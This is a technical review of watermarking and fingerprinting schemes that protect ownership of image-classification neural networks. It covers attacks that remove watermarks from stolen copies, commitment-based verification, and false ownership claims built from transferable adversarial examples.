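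No single attack from the literature removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. Transfer learning came closest. Lukas and colleagues write that it removed every watermark on CIFAR-10, although their results table lists DAWN as an exception. Two other schemes withstood it on ImageNet. They then combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the copy on softened answers so that no class appears certain, and this removed all eleven watermarks on both datasets. A thief could therefore use the combination without knowing which scheme the owner had chosen.

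### Removing an entangled watermark from a copy

Xiao and colleagues also tested removal after extraction. On CIFAR-10, their thief extracted a model with 25,000 queries and then tried to remove the watermark using 2,500 labelled images, 5% of the task's data.

Xiao and colleagues give a theoretical reason why entanglement should resist many removal methods. Training an entangled model on ordinary data also affects its answers to the triggers. They prove, for a simple type of network, that the strength of this link is at least proportional to their measure of entanglement. Earlier work had associated a strong link with resistance to removal. The experiments by Xiao and colleagues partly support this. The entangled watermark in the copies still worked on 82% of triggers after fine-pruning and on 97% after Neural Cleanse.

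Their own attack exploits how the triggers are built. An entangled trigger is a real image with an added pattern and a new label, so the model must separate the plain image from the marked one with a boundary that runs fairly close to ordinary images. A thief can disturb this boundary without knowing the pattern. The attack retrains the copy on strongly distorted images with random labels, which disrupts the decision regions around ordinary images, and mixes in undistorted images to preserve accuracy. It also resets the output layer and pushes it away from its old values.

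Xiao and colleagues compared four schemes. MEA-Defender, which Lv and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a later attempt to use entanglement to make a watermark survive extraction. Blend is a standard backdoor, and the margin-based watermark dates from 2023.

| Scheme | Success in an unmarked model | Success in the copy, before removal | Success in the copy, after removal | Copy's accuracy, before | Copy's accuracy, after |
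|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermark | 17.53% | 99.65% | 5.88% | 89.15% | 88.51% |
| MEA-Defender | 0.96% | 99.20% | 4.76% | 82.15% | 81.35% |
| Blend | 1.53% | 39.44% | 2.81% | 89.97% | 88.75% |
| Margin-based watermark | 10.00% | 10.00% | 2.00% | 71.32% | 71.11% |

Removal reduced the entangled watermark's success rate from near-perfect to well below that of an unmarked model, and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points. There was no margin-based watermark to remove, because it had not transferred to the copy.

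MEA-Defender survived extraction as well as the entangled watermark did, but it reduced the source model's accuracy more, from 93.55% to 85.93%. After the removal attack, the watermark's success rate was only 4.76%, though this was still about five times the unmarked model's rate. With 500 triggers, an owner would expect about 24 matches from the cleaned copy and five from an unmarked model. This difference might still support a claim of ownership, unless models with lower accuracy give the target label more often anyway. The cleaned copy classified only 81.35% of images correctly, compared with 93.55% for the unmarked model, so the owner would have to compare the copy with independent models of similar accuracy.

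An older method, feature shift tuning, also worked on the extracted models. Like the new attack, it moves the output layer away from its original values. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, it reduced the entangled watermark to 5.31% and MEA-Defender to 5.20%, and lowered accuracy by between 1 and 2.5 points. These results contradict their claim that existing removal methods fail against entangled watermarks. The new attack had a clearer advantage on the entangled source model, where it reduced the watermark to 8.75%, compared with 23.55% for the older method.

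A thief also has to choose the strength of the distortion without being able to check the triggers. In tests on the entangled source model, the weakest distortion left a watermark success rate of 31% to 91%, depending on another setting, while a stronger one left less than 9%. To be safer, the thief could choose a strong distortion and accept a larger loss of accuracy. The strongest setting tested left a success rate of at most about 4% and reduced accuracy by two to four percentage points.

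### Replacing altered images with an extra class

Xiao and colleagues responded to their own attack with the class-feature watermark. Its triggers are unaltered images from several unrelated classes outside the model's task, and the owner gives them all the same label. For CIFAR-10, they used 150 images from ten classes of CIFAR-100. Because no trigger is an altered version of an ordinary image, the boundary that the attack disturbs does not exist.

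After ordinary training with these triggers, the owner fine-tunes the model with the loss

L = L_Cri − λ₁ · L_RepS + λ₂ · L_CD²

L_Cri keeps the model accurate on ordinary images and triggers. L_RepS is the sum, over the network's layers, of the cosine similarity that Xiao and colleagues use to measure entanglement, and training increases it. L_CD² measures how far extraction is likely to pull the triggers apart, and training reduces it so that the triggers stay close together inside the copy. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of L_RepS and L_CD².

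The second addition matters because removal may move the whole group of triggers to another class without breaking it up. In one CIFAR-10 model, the attack cut the success rate from 100% to 19.6%, but the triggers still formed a tight cluster. Xiao and colleagues therefore count answers that match either the owner's label or a second label that the cluster tends to move to.

| Dataset | Owner's label, copy before removal | Owner's label, copy after removal |
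|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.20% | 65.60% |
| CIFAR-20 | 82.67% | 56.00% |
| Imagenette | 82.67% | 61.33% |
| DBPedia (text) | 93.12% | 73.45% |
| Speech Commands | 92.35% | 70.12% |

With both labels counted, the rate on CIFAR-10 after removal was 75% to 79%, depending on the extraction method, compared with 12% in an unmarked model. The paper's abstract gives a minimum of 70.15% across all tests, but one of its results on CIFAR-20 (CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups) is 64.67%, which is still far above the 6.67% of an unmarked model. The watermark lowered the source model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point on four of the datasets and by 2.7 points on Imagenette.

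Counting a second label makes the test more sensitive but gives an independent model another way to match, so the owner has to fix both labels in advance. Xiao and colleagues argue that the second label can be predicted from the source model, because the triggers tend to move to the class whose main direction of variation is most opposed to that of the owner's label. Even without the second label, the success rates after removal are high enough to be strong evidence.

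The class-feature watermark also survived nine older removal methods on CIFAR-10. At least 72% of the copies' answers matched one of the two labels. However, none of these methods was designed to break up a cluster of unfamiliar images.

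## Can someone claim a network that is not theirs?

The attacks described so far help a thief escape a justified claim. An ownership test can also support a false claim, in which apparently valid evidence identifies an innocent developer's independent model as a copy. The 2018 safeguards stop an impostor who relies on luck or invents the evidence after seeing the model, but not one who prepares, in advance, images that most networks get wrong in the same way.

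### What the commitments prevent

A commitment must be hiding, so nobody can work out its contents, and binding, so its maker cannot later open it to show something else. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the commitments to the triggers on a time-stamped bulletin board, such as a blockchain.

When the owner opens the published commitments for a judge, the judge can check that the owner has not swapped an image or a label since publication. The judge still has to confirm that the chosen labels are wrong, because if they were correct, any accurate model would match them.

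An impostor who claimed the owner's published commitments would have to open them without knowing their contents. A hiding commitment is compatible with practically any contents, so any opening the impostor found would almost certainly differ from the owner's. The binding property rules out such a second opening. This argument is the core of the 2018 paper's proof of unforgeability.

The timestamp guards against evidence chosen to fit a model after its release. *MeMark* (2026), a paper on watermarks for spiking neural networks (networks whose units communicate in brief pulses), tested such a choice on an unmodified model. At first, the model's outputs matched 16 of the 32 bits in a claimant's key, as expected by chance. When the claimant selected pairs of output tokens to fit the model's existing tendencies, all 32 matched. A commitment made before the model's release prevents this and also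 restricts honest owners. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), on identifying language models, points out that an owner cannot search afterwards for a secret that happens to fit a stranger's model.

### How many triggers rule out luck

An impostor could still commit to some images and labels and hope that a later model's outputs match them. Adi and colleagues assume that a model assigns random labels to images that have no correct label. With |L| classes, each of the impostor's labels then matches with probability 1/|L|, but at least a fraction 1 − e of them must match, where e is the error rate that the judge tolerates.

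Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an average of independent outcomes exceeds its expected value by a given amount t. For X matches among |T| triggers,

Pr[X/|T| ≥ 1/|L| + t] ≤ exp(−2|T|t²)

The impostor needs t = 1 − e − 1/|L|. For the right-hand side to be at most 2⁻ⁿ, 2|T|t² must be at least n · ln 2, which gives

|T| ≥ n · ln 2 / (2(1 − e − 1/|L|)²)

With ten classes, e = 0.1 and a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion), the formula gives 27.7/1.28 ≈ 21.7, so 22 triggers suffice. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact binomial calculation gives 15. With only two classes, the formula gives 87, so the 100 triggers in the 2018 experiments were more than enough.

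The formula in the 2018 paper instead divides n · ln 2 by 1/|L| + e − 1. That divisor is −0.8 in this example, so any number of triggers would satisfy the formula. This is presumably a slip, and it does not affect the experiments.

*MeMark* warns that an impostor can improve the odds by registering many keys. If each of a million keys has a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of matching a particular model, the chance that at least one matches is about one in a million. A few more triggers would offset this increase.

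### Checking a claim in public

The judge's check reveals the secret because someone has to look at each image to decide whether its label is wrong. Adi and colleagues' proposal for repeated public checks therefore separates this step from the rest, using a technique called cut-and-choose:

1. The owner commits to 4n image-label pairs, where n sets the level of security, and publishes the commitments.
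2. A cryptographic hash of all the commitments produces one unpredictable bit per pair. Changing any commitment would change the bits, so the owner cannot decide which pairs they select.
3. The owner opens the selected pairs, about half of the total, and anyone can check that their labels are wrong.
4. The owner trains only the unopened pairs into the model, so the disclosure gives away nothing about the watermark.
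5. In a dispute, the owner gives a zero-knowledge proof. It shows that the owner can open the remaining commitments and that the suspect model gives the committed labels on all but a fraction ε of them, without revealing the images or labels.

A cheat would want to include correctly labelled pairs, because every accurate model matches them. Each pair has an even chance of being opened, so k correctly labelled pairs all stay unopened with probability 2⁻ᵏ. This makes it extremely unlikely that more than n of the roughly 2n unopened pairs are correctly labelled. But up to half of them could be, and all the permitted misses could then fall on the other half. The protocol therefore guarantees an error of at most 2ε, instead of ε, on the properly mislabelled triggers. Using more pairs brings this limit closer to ε.

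The proof also requires both sides to write the suspect model's computation as a circuit, so both need the model's parameters. It would work for a published copy, but a thief who runs the model as an online service could withhold the parameters.

### A second watermark on a stolen model

A thief can train another watermark into a stolen model and then claim to own it. The model then passes the ownership test for both the thief and the real owner. *Forging the Unforgeable* (2024) considers a similar dispute over watermarked datasets, in which the accused produces a forged watermark as counter-evidence. Without cryptographic timestamps, the owner cannot prove whose watermark came first.

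Adi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could distinguish an owner's original mark from one added later. They took networks trained from the start with one trigger set and added a second set of 100 images, using as many passes through the data as the first had received. After further fine-tuning, the networks still gave the first set's labels, but accuracy on the second set fell sharply. In the paper's other results, too, marks added to a finished network were less durable. An owner who had also marked a finished network could therefore not count on that mark outlasting a later one.

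Jia and colleagues propose that the owner fine-prune the disputed copy on data labelled by the source model. Those labels carry information about the owner's watermark but none about the thief's. In their test, pruning less than 10% of the neurons removed the thief's watermark and left the owner's in place. To use the method against the owner, the thief would need data labelled by some other source, and could have trained a model honestly with that data.

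Both methods alter the disputed model, so a judge would need its parameters. Comparing dates is simpler. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) describes a procedure in which the owner makes a timestamped commitment to their identity, the model and the triggers. If two parties have valid claims, the earlier one prevails. A thief can add a watermark only after obtaining the model, so an owner who committed before releasing it will have the earlier date. However, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with such a timestamp.

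### False claims prepared in advance

The earlier date helps a dishonest accuser who prepared evidence before the innocent developer trained a model. The 2018 proof was meant to rule this out. It assumes that a newly trained model rarely errs on an image that has a correct label and answers at random on one that doesn't. In either case, the model would give the labels the accuser chose beforehand on too few triggers to support the claim.

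Different networks often make the same mistakes. An adversarial example is an input altered, often almost imperceptibly, to make a network err, and an example made for one network often fools others trained for the same task. A network's answers to images chosen by someone who has never seen it are therefore not necessarily random. Requiring owners to draw their labels at random does not help, because the judge sees only the finished triggers and cannot tell how the accuser chose them.

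Liu and colleagues turned this into an attack. The accuser trains a model on data similar to what the victim is likely to use, along with m helper models. For an image x with correct label y, the accuser then tries to increase

𝓛(x, y) = L(F_A(x), y) + (1/m) Σᵢ L(Fᵢ(x), y)

𝓛 is the classification error, F_A is the accuser's model and F₁ … F_m are the helper models. In each of 100 rounds, the accuser shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases 𝓛. No pixel moves more than 16 units from its original value (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), so the picture remains recognisable. The accuser records the resulting wrong label, commits to the image and label, and waits. The accuser's own model needs no watermark training, since it already gives the recorded labels.

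The accuser can use any wrong label for the 2018 watermark, but the entangled watermark gives all its triggers the same target label. The accuser therefore has to push every image towards one class by setting y to the target label and reducing 𝓛. Such targeted examples generally transfer less well. An optional step in the honest procedure of Jia and colleagues does the opposite, altering the triggers so that an unmarked model becomes less likely to give the target label. They also warn that a carelessly chosen trigger can cause an accidental false claim. For instance, a horizontal line near the top of a handwritten 1 can make it look like a 7.

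### How often the false claims succeeded

The outcome depends on how many matches the judge requires. Liu and colleagues compared three thresholds, which the judge would set before hearing any claim:

- The independent threshold is the highest match rate among several independent models. It catches most thieves but makes false claims easy.
- The extracted threshold is the lowest rate among several extracted models. It makes false claims hardest but lets more thieves escape.
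- The mixed threshold is the average over both groups, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most sensible in practice.

They tested six schemes with 100 triggers each and averaged the results over five runs. Both image datasets had ten classes, since the ImageNet test used only ten of the original thousand. The table gives the percentage of triggers matched for the two USENIX watermarks.

| Test | Independent threshold | Mixed threshold | Extracted threshold | False claim, different data and architecture | False claim, different data only | False claim, different architecture only |
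|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2018 watermark | 10.0 | 29.0 | 48.0 | 94.3 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10, entangled | 1.8 | 32.9 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
| ImageNet, 2018 watermark | 15.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 72.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, entangled | 12.0 | 37.5 | 63.0 | 87.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 |
| Amazon Rekognition, 2018 watermark | 25.7 | 42.4 | 59.0 | 68.4 | – | – |
| Amazon Rekognition, entangled | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 68.0 | – | – |

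Every false claim passed even the extracted threshold. Luck cannot explain this, because random answers on CIFAR-10 would produce at least 29 matches in 100 only about once in ten million attempts.

Targeted examples transferred less well than untargeted ones in two of the three CIFAR-10 settings, but better on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues explain that different ImageNet models tend to make different mistakes on untargeted examples. The entangled watermark's single target label therefore offers no dependable protection.

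The 2018 paper's formal Verify algorithm is stricter than these thresholds, since it allows only as many misses as the model's error rate. The CIFAR-10 suspect in the hardest setting was 86.3% accurate, which would allow 13 misses in 100, so an average false claim, at 94.3%, would still pass. The corresponding ImageNet claim, at 72.6%, would fail. But a judge applying this rule would also clear thieves whose copies kept only part of a watermark.

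Liu and colleagues built their triggers for Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, without knowing its architecture or training data. They used two helper models and CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. In five published examples, the service scored the original faces as female with at least 99.8% confidence and the altered versions as male with 88.3% to 99.9% confidence.

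The thresholds in this test are less convincing than the altered faces. With two possible labels, an independent model should match about half of the randomly labelled abstract images, yet the mixed threshold for the 2018 watermark was only 42.4%. For the entangled watermark, extracted models matched fewer triggers than independent ones, so an honest owner could not have proved a theft either. Still, the test shows that an accuser can prepare images that fool an unknown commercial model more than two-thirds of the time.

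The attack takes little computing time. For CIFAR-10, training each of the ten helpers took 18 minutes and making the triggers took about 14 minutes, on one graphics processor. The same triggers can be used against any number of later models. The accuser's model can be mediocre, since one with 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the mixed threshold for every scheme on CIFAR-10. The main requirement is data of the same kind as the victim's. All the experiments assume that the accuser has such data, which may not hold for models trained on rare or private collections.

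*SWAP* (2025) describes the same threat to soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt the image-and-text model CLIP to a task. A dishonest developer can register transferable test images before the victim's work exists.

### Possible remedies and their costs

The public check by cut-and-choose would not expose these triggers, because their labels are wrong. A cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the prescribed procedure would not help either, because it can cover only the computation after the images are chosen, and the accuser can alter the images before then.

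Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge train several independent models and run the accuser's triggers on them. If all of these models test as stolen, the judge rejects the claim. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a conference talk on the same work, describe this as effective for all schemes. Training the models requires substantial computation and suitable data, but disputes should be rare and the judge can reuse the models.

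An accuser could use repeated claims to try to learn how the judge's models behave, then design triggers that fool the suspect model but not the judge's. The judge would therefore have to limit claims or charge for them. Timestamps also remain essential, because without them the accuser could query the suspect model first and make triggers that work on it alone.

Alternatively, the judge could choose the triggers. For the 2018 watermark, the judge would give the owner a set of images and labels. For the entangled watermark, the owner would first have to submit the model to the judge. The accuser could not then use adversarial examples as triggers, but the judge would have to handle every model that anyone wants to protect, including the great majority that never lead to a dispute.

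Innocent developers could also protect themselves by adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the match rate of a false claim from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered their model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times longer. The reduced match rate is still above the mixed threshold of 29.0%, so the claim would fail only under a stricter threshold. An accuser could also use larger alterations, although a judge might notice them.

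Fingerprints are identifiers taken from a model without altering it, and many fingerprinting methods compare two models' outputs on chosen test images. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed that an accuser can make a false claim by choosing unusually easy images, which all good models classify correctly and with high confidence. In one test on photographs of dogs, such images reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. The paper also proposes a remedy.

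Their own method requires the model's outputs to encode a target registered beforehand, such as a logo of 256 black or white pixels. The owner adjusts the test images, without changing the model, until the outputs give the right bits. In one version, each bit depends on whether the model responds similarly to an image before and after the adjustment. The verifier accepts a claim if no more than 80 of the 256 bits are wrong. Random bits would pass this test less than once in a billion attempts.

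Shao and colleagues recognised all 48 reused models in their tests and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent ones. Two-thirds of those comparisons involved models derived from a network for a different task (dogs instead of flowers, or the reverse), which makes false alarms less likely. They also tested false claims in which the accuser had optimised the test images on independent models, as Liu and colleagues had done, and every claim failed. Preparing the images takes less than 0.6 hours per model.

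The one-in-a-billion figure, like the 2018 trigger calculation, applies only to an accuser who relies on chance. Shao and colleagues have not proved that their method resists deliberately chosen images. Their accuser's helper models were trained on ImageNet, so helpers trained for the suspect's own task might do better. The method also depends on a trusted registry to timestamp the fingerprints. No such registry exists yet, but they suggest that intellectual property offices or AI regulators could run one.
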